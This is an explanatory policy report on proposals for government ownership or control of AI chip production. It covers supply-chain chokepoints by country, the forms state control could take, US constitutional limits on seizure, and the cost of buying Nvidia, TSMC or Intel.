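# Government Control of AI Chip Production: Proposals and Feasibility

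## What nationalising AI chip production could mean

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company or factory to state ownership, with or without its owners' consent. Nationalising AI chip production would give a government some or all of the businesses that make the processors that run advanced artificial intelligence. Few people propose exactly that. Most plans for government control leave the factories in private hands and seek something narrower, such as a share of the profits, priority access to output, a limit on the number of chips or a record of where each chip goes. However, the United States bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and in November 2026 President Trump said he had thought about a stake in Nvidia.

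An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known. They have little in common with the chip in a phone or laptop, and one Nvidia H100 costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Compute is the computing power available for AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and a foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips designed by other companies.

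CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes that Nvidia designs processors but depends on a Taiwanese foundry to manufacture them. A government that bought Nvidia would get engineers, designs, software and contracts, but no production line.

### Why advanced AI needs so many chips

Computers train a model by doing a vast amount of arithmetic to adjust its internal numbers until its output fits the training data. More of this arithmetic, known as compute, has reliably produced better models. Scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of compute and data used to train it. The relation is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. Scaling laws are less useful for predicting when a model will gain a particular skill.

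*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for thinking about chips as a policy instrument. It reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, multiplying some 350 million times, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. At those rates, compute grew about sixteenfold in two years while computing power per dollar at most doubled, so developers had to spend at least eight times as much. The extra money went mostly on larger numbers of chips working together, which is why developers needed giant data centres.

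Running a finished model also takes chips. A single copy may need only a few dozen, but a service with many users needs thousands. Sastry and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that running models accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing work. A limit on chips would therefore affect how widely companies can offer AI as well as how powerful a model they can train.

### Why people who want to steer AI look to chips

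Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that governments could govern compute.

- Detectability: large AI systems need industrial buildings, heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, of the kind Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by pulling the plug. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can have the same computing power.
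- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth.
- Supply-chain concentration: a handful of firms control the hardest steps, and newcomers need many years and billions of dollars to join them. The concentration has lasted. World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) notes that a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, at roughly $380 million each.

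The other ingredients of AI do much worse on these tests. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may direct skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compare compute, data, algorithms and talent, and rate only compute "high" on all four properties.

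Developers could not easily get around government control of AI chips by training on ordinary devices. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the largest training run so far on scattered machines was about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Training one leading model on consumer hardware would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

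The case has gaps, and Sastry and colleagues list most of them. A state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given ability, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective over time. Some narrow systems, including military ones, are dangerous even at small scale. Once a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) leak or are made public, people can run copies on hardware too modest to notice. Whoever controls compute also holds a great deal of power and could abuse it.

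None of the four properties requires public ownership. Privately owned chips are as easy to count as state-owned ones, and private fabs are as hard to hide. The paper considers several options for governments to affect the supply of chips, without endorsing any of them. The closest to a state takeover is a public body that would buy the chips at market value but not take over the factories.

### The forms of control

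State control of chip production runs from outright ownership to none at all. From strongest to weakest, the main forms are:

1. Full ownership: the state holds all the shares, or the factory itself, and can appoint the managers and set the output.
2. Part-ownership: the state holds an equity stake, which brings a share of the company's value and may or may not bring votes.
3. Veto rights: a special "golden share" lets a government block certain decisions without owning the company.
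4. Compulsory orders: a company must by law fill a government's order before its other orders.
5. State purchase and allocation: a public body, or "compute reserve", buys most new AI chips and decides when to release them and to whom.
6. Production caps: the law limits how many AI chips companies may make in a year.
7. Licensing and inspection of factories: a fab must register with the government and admit inspectors, but nobody tells it how much to make.
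8. Rules only on data centres: chipmakers produce and sell freely, and the duties fall on the sites where the chips run.

Only full and partial state ownership change who owns the business. Vetoes, compulsory orders, state purchase and caps are forms of command, because the government makes decisions that managers or markets would otherwise make. Inspection is monitoring, and by itself it changes only what the government knows.

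The ranking is rough, because a large ownership stake can give a government less control than a limited power to direct a company. Intel's filing described the US government's 9.9 per cent stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. That stake gives Washington less control over what Intel makes than a production cap would. At US Steel, by contrast, the government took a golden share in June 2025 that gave it influence over the board and a veto over many major decisions. Good Morning America reported that the government kept no financial stake in the company.

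Governments also exert pressure that fits none of the eight headings. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, which record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The government had leverage before it acquired its Intel shares because the company was waiting for federal grants. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, reportedly under heavy lobbying from the White House, when the government owned no part of the company.

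### Three aims that pull apart

People call for public control of AI chips for at least three reasons: to secure the national supply, to give the public a share of the profits, or to limit dangerous AI. They often use the same words for all three goals, but each requires a different kind of control.

A government worried about supply wants more chips from factories it can rely on, and it wants its own orders to come first. More than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors come from Taiwan, and CSIS describes Intel as the only US-headquartered company that can produce advanced chips. The US government therefore bought Intel shares, aiming to revive the company, support a critical industry and bolster jobs, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. But money, customers and priority orders are what help supply, and a government can provide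 these with or without shares. Brookings (2026) also concluded that control of the whole chain behind AI, from minerals to models, is structurally infeasible for almost any country.

The public can share in chipmakers' profits without the government having a vote in how the companies are run. The government's Intel stake has provided a share of the gains rather well. The government funded it with $8.9 billion of support that it had already awarded but not yet paid, and by April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion. A levy can also bring the public revenue from Nvidia's chips without public ownership of Nvidia. Since January 2026, a licensing rule has directed part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China to the US government. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* estimates that share at 15 to 20 per cent.

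Limiting dangerous AI requires knowing how many chips exist and where they are, and having some way to limit their number or restrict their use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt advanced AI development on demand. They treat controls on specialised chips as one way to sustain a long moratorium. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a recommended course of action called Plan A. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes how the American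 and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and submit to inspection. Astral Codex Ten likens this to the American rules for makers of controlled medicines, which remain private companies.

These aims conflict most over how many chips to make. Supply policy aims to increase the number of chips and a shareholder wants more sales, but a safety regime may need fewer chips, or slower growth in their number. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues, using Nvidia as an example, that if the public fund grows with Nvidia's value, the government has a reason to remove regulations and encourage AI adoption, whether or not that adoption is responsible. A determined government could resist this incentive, and a state that owned a fab outright could also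 order it to slow down without passing a new law.

Even so, the order would apply only to that fab, while a cap can cover every producer within a country's reach. The order would also not reassure a rival country. Plan A's inspections are meant to let the United States and China each see where the chips are without trusting the other, and a government-owned factory would need foreign inspectors as much as a private one, perhaps more.

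### Owning chipmakers and owning AI developers

Most of the 2026 debate about "nationalising AI" concerns the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* called for a direct public stake in the largest AI companies. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the case for going beyond half is stronger than most people realise. Jacobin also published *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), a reply to an article by Dustin Guastella supporting the Sanders proposal. It objects that AI is a weapon for cheapening labour and that changing the owner would not alter this. In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed taking over the two firms if investors abandon them. The White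 House has also looked at taking stakes in AI firms. Semafor reported in June on how it might structure them, but thought that probably none would materialise.

A government that owned an AI developer could decide what that company trains, how it tests its models and whether it releases them, but would have no control over competitors. Owning a chipmaker would give the government influence over chips that many developers need, though it would learn little about how they used the chips after delivery. Some companies do both (Google designs its own AI chips and also trains models), but most do not.

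State ownership of AI development is not a safety policy either. Barnett and Scher examine a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and establish control over it worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because fewer people would have access, but the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as high. These ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour a halt to development, but they show that some of the people most worried about AI regard a government takeover as one of the dangers.

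There are few explicit calls to nationalise a chipmaker. The clearest comes from former members of Intel's board, in a September commentary in Fortune (2025). They want the government, supported by a consortium of American chip-design firms, to buy all of Intel's public stock, and a separate foundry to be formed from Intel's manufacturing assets. They aim to secure supply for the design firms, which would otherwise continue to depend on foreign factories. The scheme also mixes public and private involvement. The former directors say Nvidia, Apple, Google and others could easily afford the purchase, so private firms might end up with much of the ownership.

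Other proposals stop well short of this. The New Republic's *The One Area Where Democrats Should Follow Trump's Lead* treats the Intel deal as a precedent that the left could turn into a more democratic form of public ownership. Trump's idea is for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. It already owns stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. At the start of December 2026, Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and it was unclear how the government would acquire the stake. The government received its Intel shares in return for federal grants, but Nvidia has received no equivalent funding that could be converted into shares.

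## How an AI chip is made and which governments can reach each step

Nvidia's B300 is a useful chip to follow through the supply chain because its family, Blackwell, supplies more of today's AI computing than any other. Blackwell accounted for half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by the middle of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A Blackwell chip joins two large processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. American engineers design the processor. A Taiwanese company makes it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and South Korean companies supply most of the world's HBM.

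A government has the most power over factories on its own territory, which it can buy, seize, inspect or give orders to. If a factory is abroad, the government may still be able to block a sale through export controls, usually because the product depends on technology from the government's own country. The United States takes this furthest with its foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made entirely abroad if the maker used American software or machines. Export controls can stop a delivery, but they cannot make a foreign company produce anything or give the government a share in the business.

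### Design, wafers and chemicals

Chip designers turn a list of requirements into a layout of billions of transistors. The layout is data, which a specialist workshop turns into masks, the patterned plates a fab uses to print the chip. Nvidia does most of its own design work, but other companies share theirs with partners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names the American firm Broadcom as Google's long-standing design partner, while Amazon's in-house team works with Marvell and Alchip. Expanding design capacity requires engineers rather than buildings, though a new AI chip usually takes two years or more to design.

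All these companies depend on design software from three main suppliers: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based unit of a German group. The US government used this dependence in May 2025, when it told the suppliers to get licences for sales to China. It dropped the demand in July.

Manufacture starts with a disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across. The two largest makers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese and have roughly half the market. GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea make most of the rest. Japanese firms also dominate photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the circuit pattern is formed. JSR, a leading photoresist maker, has belonged to a Japanese state-backed fund since 2024, so public ownership already exists in this part of the supply chain.

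Materials suppliers tend to follow the fabs, but slowly. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim, the former chief economist of the US chip-subsidy office, recalls Taiwanese suppliers telling him to come back when America had a third fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan. China also has leverage over this step through its export controls on certain minerals.

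### Lithography and other factory machines

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist, and other machines then etch the exposed areas, deposit new material and check the result.

The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser produces this light by turning tiny droplets of tin into a glowing plasma. Mirrors direct the light to the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb it. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, is based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands and also has manufacturing sites in Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

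ASML buys its optics from a single supplier, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. If Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business", according to ASML's *Strategic report*. heise online's *Lithography systems* lists Trumpf, another German company, among the suppliers that limit how fast ASML can grow. Germany therefore has some power over EUV lithography, which maps of the chip industry often leave out.

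New machines arrive slowly. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Its expansion plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and the company expects demand to exceed that supply. Chipmakers are ordering machines for 2028, and some have asked about 2030.

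Dutch and American law both require ASML to get export licences for EUV machines and some older models. The Dutch government could block exports of new EUV machines by itself, but the machines already in Taiwan would keep printing chips until they needed parts or service that ASML could no longer provide. A Dutch embargo would therefore limit future capacity far more than this year's chip output.

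The United States and Japan lead in most of the other equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Japan's Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in older, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. Since 2023 Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Some tools that used to take three to six months to deliver now take as long as eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

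### Making the processor

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes the B300's two processor dies. Turning a blank wafer into one covered in finished dies takes several months and many hundreds of steps.

TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9 per cent, China's SMIC 5.4 per cent and the American company GlobalFoundries 3.2 per cent, according to the TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's position in AI, where it makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Intel, which mostly makes its own designs, is the main American alternative.

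TSMC's most important fabs are in Taiwan, but it also has plants in Arizona. Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea and is building in Texas, and Intel's advanced fabs are in the United States and Ireland. Projects under way in the United States should raise the country's chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030. It would still have only about 10 per cent of world output, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

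Production is concentrated partly because, as Kim points out, a leading-edge fab costs so much up front that a large cluster in one place lowers the average cost of a chip. Customers also cannot easily switch foundries, because they adapt each design to one foundry's process. A government that took over Samsung's foundry therefore could not simply start making Nvidia's current chips there.

A new advanced fab generally takes two to four years to reach volume production. TSMC has also struggled to predict how much equipment it needs, and a company executive said that by July 2026 it expected to need 1.9 times its original estimate.

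### High-bandwidth memory

HBM begins as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer. The manufacturer thins the memory dies, stacks them and runs tiny vertical wires through the stack. A base die at the bottom connects the memory to the processor.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent (rounded), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Bernstein, a research firm, used Korean export records to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Both companies are South Korean, so a change in the lead would make little difference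 to which government has authority over the supply.

Kim describes ordinary memory as a standard product that customers can buy from any of the three makers. HBM is less interchangeable. SK Hynix's trouble meeting the signal requirements for HBM4, the newest generation, delayed customer approval and pushed mass production back to the third quarter. All three companies have now qualified to supply HBM4 for Rubin, Nvidia's next family of chips. If a government took control of one supplier, Nvidia could buy from the other two, but they could not quickly make up the lost volume.

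New capacity takes a year or more even when a project is well advanced. Micron expects its new plant in Taiwan to start shipping in mid-2027, instead of at the end of that year as previously planned. Its packaging plant in Singapore should add HBM capacity in the first half of 2027 (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*).

Memory is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, while the share spent on processor dies stayed at 13 to 14 per cent.

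### Packaging, testing and server assembly

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one unit. TSMC's method is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. The company places the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. The short, dense connections let the processor read memory far faster than it could across an ordinary board.

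TSMC also dominates packaging. The research firm DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 26 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2027 and TSMC to package 85.8 per cent of them, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Most of TSMC's packaging plants are in Taiwan. Nvidia's first AI wafer from Arizona still had to be sent across the Pacific for packaging.

Packaging capacity can grow faster than fab capacity. Industry estimates put CoWoS capacity at more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* forecasts slower growth, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, with much of the expansion in Arizona.

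Customers are also looking for alternatives. Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor offer similar packaging, and Amazon plans to use Intel's method for some of its chips in the first half of 2027. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but production will not increase until the first half of 2028.

Testing has also become a constraint on production. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long. Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne make most of the test machines.

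Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the finished chips into servers and racks. They are Taiwanese but have factories in Mexico, the United States, China and elsewhere. This step would be the easiest for a government to copy and the least useful to own, because assemblers can set up new lines much faster than a chipmaker can build a fab. It is a good place to count chips, though, because an assembler knows how many go into each rack and who bought the rack.

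### Telling AI chips from phone and computer chips

AI processors share factories with chips for phones and laptops. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines make processors for the iPhone 17 (Evertiq, *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share*, 2026), and Nvidia's Rubin AI processor will also use a 3-nanometre process.

AI's share of production varies widely between steps. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor dies. A government that cut advanced wafer production across the board to slow AI would therefore have cut roughly seven wafers of other chips for each wafer of AI chips, while a limit on HBM or CoWoS would have affected almost only AI chips.

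The same imbalance explains why AI chip production in 2025 was short of memory and packaging rather than processors. Designers could outbid phone makers for wafers, but nobody had spare HBM to sell. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to limit production more as AI takes a larger share of them.

A finished AI chip is easy to recognise by its size and the HBM beside it. A lithography machine can print at most 858 square millimetres in one step, and each of a B300's two dies is close to this limit. A phone processor is usually nearer 100 square millimetres and has no HBM beside it. The difference is growing. TSMC already mass-produces packages 5.5 times the single-step limit, with up to 12 memory stacks, and plans packages more than 14 times the limit, with up to 24 stacks, by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*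 (2026).

Inspectors can also tell AI chips from other chips long before the wafers are cut. Each design needs its own masks, so the foundry knows which wafers will become AI chips. This is one reason *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the concentrated supply chain to track new chips.

However, a legal definition based on one physical feature would soon have gaps. AMD's and Nvidia's new server processors, which are not AI chips in the usual sense, will need CoWoS-style packaging in 2027. Some chips for running AI models use the type of memory found in phones instead of HBM. A memory maker can also switch production lines between HBM and ordinary DRAM, as SK Hynix did when its HBM4 was late. A sensible rule would combine computing speed, memory bandwidth and the chip's ability to connect to other chips. Designers could still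 keep their chips just under the limits, but those chips would be less useful for training large models.

### China's separate chain

China has firms at most of these steps, and the state helps fund many of them. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, whose largest shareholders include state-linked companies, manufactures the chips. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the country's main DRAM maker.

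Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026). About half will come from its new Ascend 950 line. But chip counts are a poor guide to computing power, because Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's entire 2026 output will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year.

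Huawei has become a major supplier of AI chips to China, but estimates of its market share and Nvidia's vary widely. The market researcher IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips and 572,000 Huawei chips shipped there in the first half of 2026, or 34 and 28 per cent of the total, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Bernstein measures sales revenue instead and gives Huawei about half the market and Nvidia only 8 per cent, according to 莊 (2026) in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*.

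Epoch AI regards HBM as the main obstacle to higher production. The United States has barred Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling it to China since December 2024, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the type in Blackwell, to Chinese chip designers and should begin limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's stacks work, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei already sells a card with HBM it describes as its own, but has not said who makes the memory.

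This weakness is specific to HBM. CXMT held 9 per cent of the overall world DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). It has three working fabs and is building more.

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and leaves fewer working chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) places the process behind the Ascend 950PR in the 7-nanometre class, a generation or more behind the one TSMC uses for Blackwell. Chinese chipmakers made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025 and want to make more than 500,000 by 2030. Analysts think China needs at least ten years to match today's EUV machines.

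Bernstein forecasts that Chinese AI chip supply will rise from 39 per cent of domestic demand in 2026 to more than 100 per cent in 2028. That looks optimistic while HBM is so scarce. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, expects limited production capacity to hold Chinese chips back through 2028, and the constraint to ease only after about five years.

For now China also relies on foreign chips, including those it uses through cloud services abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated the total at 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, and expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of the 2027 total.

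Beijing can own, command and inspect this domestic chain more freely than any Western government could control its own. It already tries to direct demand. Officials privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and a vice-premier reportedly described large AI users who refuse Chinese chips as traitors. But the chain still depends on imported machines, so the Netherlands and the United States could slow its expansion further. China accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, and most of the machines it bought were older models.

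### What each government could control

The table shows where governments have legal authority. "Main" means the leading firms or plants are in the country, and "part" means some of them are. In both cases the government could own, command or inspect what is there. "Block" means the government also restricts some sales by companies abroad.

| Step | United States | Taiwan | Netherlands | South Korea | Japan | China | Others |
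|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | Main, block | Part | – | – | – | Own chain | Germany |
| Wafers, chemicals and minerals | Part | Part | – | Part | Main | Minerals, own chain | Germany |
| EUV machines | Part, block | Part | Main | Part | – | – | Germany (optics and lasers) |
| Other factory machines | Main, block | – | Part | Part | Main | Own chain | – |
| Advanced processors | Part, block | Main | – | Part | – | Own chain | Ireland |
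| High-bandwidth memory | Part, block | Part | – | Main | Part | Early production | Singapore |
| Packaging and testing | Part | Main | – | Part | Part | Own chain | Malaysia, Singapore |
| Server assembly | Part, block | Main | – | – | – | Part | Mexico |

Taiwan alone could stop most of the world's AI chip production within days by ordering TSMC to halt, though it could not sustain production without foreign machines, chemicals and memory. South Korea could cut off more than four-fifths of the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would have nearly as much effect once stocks ran out. Japan could do similar damage by withholding photoresist. The Netherlands has a monopoly on EUV lithography machines, but withholding them would take years to have a similar effect.

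The United States has the widest legal reach of any government, but also the largest gap between its power to block chip production and its ability to make chips itself. It could stop Nvidia from sending its designs to a foundry, or block American tools and software from reaching almost any advanced fab, but it could not produce Nvidia's B300 at home today in any quantity. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) concludes that the country will never be entirely self-sufficient in chips and should work with its allies on the critical bottlenecks.

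The smallest group of states that could control the whole chain depends on the group's aim. Owning or commanding every step behind a chip like the B300 would require at least six states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany. Without Germany, the other five could still run existing EUV machines, but ASML could not build new ones. The six would not control China's own chain.

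A cap on the number of AI chips needs fewer governments, because it only has to reach the fabs that make advanced processors. Nearly all of these are in Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and China. Those four governments could limit world output, provided the United States used its authority over Intel to cover the company's plant in Ireland. They would soon need Japan as well, where the state-backed foundry Rapidus plans to start making 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Dutch cooperation would help keep the number of governments small, because no new country can build a leading-edge fab without ASML's machines.

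When several governments have authority over the same company, they may give it incompatible orders. ASML tells investors that countries hit by export controls could retaliate with their own rules, leaving it with conflicting legal duties. It also lists the "potential nationalization of assets" as a business risk. Its leading example of geopolitical exposure is Taiwan, where it has factories and suppliers and made a quarter of its 2025 sales.

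## Taking ownership of chipmakers

A government can take ownership of a chipmaker in four ways. It can negotiate a purchase, accept shares in return for a subsidy, levy a tax that companies pay in shares, or seize the business by law. Since August 2025, the United States has traded subsidies for shares in Intel and a growing number of smaller firms. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a tax paid in shares. The US government has never bought or seized a leading chipmaker outright. It could do so with an act of Congress and full payment, but this would be enormously expensive, and foreign companies own the most important factories.

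### What US law allows

A negotiated purchase raises the fewest constitutional problems, because the owners agree to it. The government still needs money from Congress and an agency with the legal power to hold shares. If it wants the company to act as a government agency, the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also requires a law that specifically authorises the acquisition.

Congress can also authorise a compulsory purchase. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property, including shares and factories, for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts normally take this to mean fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, so a compulsory purchase would not make the company cheaper. An owner who thinks the payment is too low can sue for more, but generally cannot stop a taking that Congress has authorised.

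The president cannot seize companies alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could shut them. The companies kept their shares and their managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf, so the government took control more than ownership. Truman argued that the army needed the steel and that his constitutional powers were enough, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. The strike went ahead and lasted about seven weeks.

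Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson reasoned that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress. Truman was in the weakest position, because Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947. A president who seized Intel's fabs today would face a similar challenge, since no current law clearly allows the takeover of a chip company. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first, but it does not change who owns a factory. Congress would have to pass a law that identified the companies, stated the public purpose, provided the money and settled who would run the business.

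### What Nvidia, TSMC and Intel would cost

Nvidia was worth $3.351 trillion when markets closed on 4 December 2026, according to Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*. TSMC was worth $1.95 trillion a day earlier, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing (NYSE:TSM) Stock Jumps 1.3%*. The government's stake in Intel was worth $27.1 billion on 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). If that stake is still 9.9 per cent of the company, Intel is worth about $274 billion. The true figure is somewhat higher because Intel has sold new shares to other investors since the deal.

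The table compares these values with federal spending, which came to about $7 trillion in the year to September 2025.

| Company | Market value, early December 2026 | Share of a year's federal spending | Could Congress compel a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.35 trillion | 48% | Yes |
| TSMC | $1.95 trillion | 28% | Only of its US plants |
| Intel | About $0.27 trillion | 4% | Yes |
| All three | About $5.6 trillion | 80% | |

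Buyers of listed companies commonly pay 20 to 40 per cent above the market price. At a 30 per cent premium, all three companies would cost about $7.2 trillion, slightly more than the federal government spends in a year. The Troubled Asset Relief Program, the rescue fund that Congress created in the 2008 financial crisis, had $700 billion, which would buy Intel twice but only a fifth of Nvidia.

Congress would also struggle to set a budget in advance, because chipmakers' market values change quickly. Nvidia lost about $281 billion in value on 4 December, roughly as much as Intel is worth. TSMC was worth $1.427 trillion at the end of March, according to Taipei Times' *TSMC doubles market cap, climbs to ninth in rankings* (2026). A budget matching that value would have been more than a quarter too small by December.

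The government could borrow to buy a chipmaker, and would get a valuable asset for its money. TSMC's shares trade at about 24 times its yearly profit, which gives a buyer a return of roughly 4 per cent a year at current profits, about what the US Treasury has recently paid to borrow for ten years. The public would gain financially only if profits grew faster than investors already expect, or if the government paid less than the market price, as it did at Intel.

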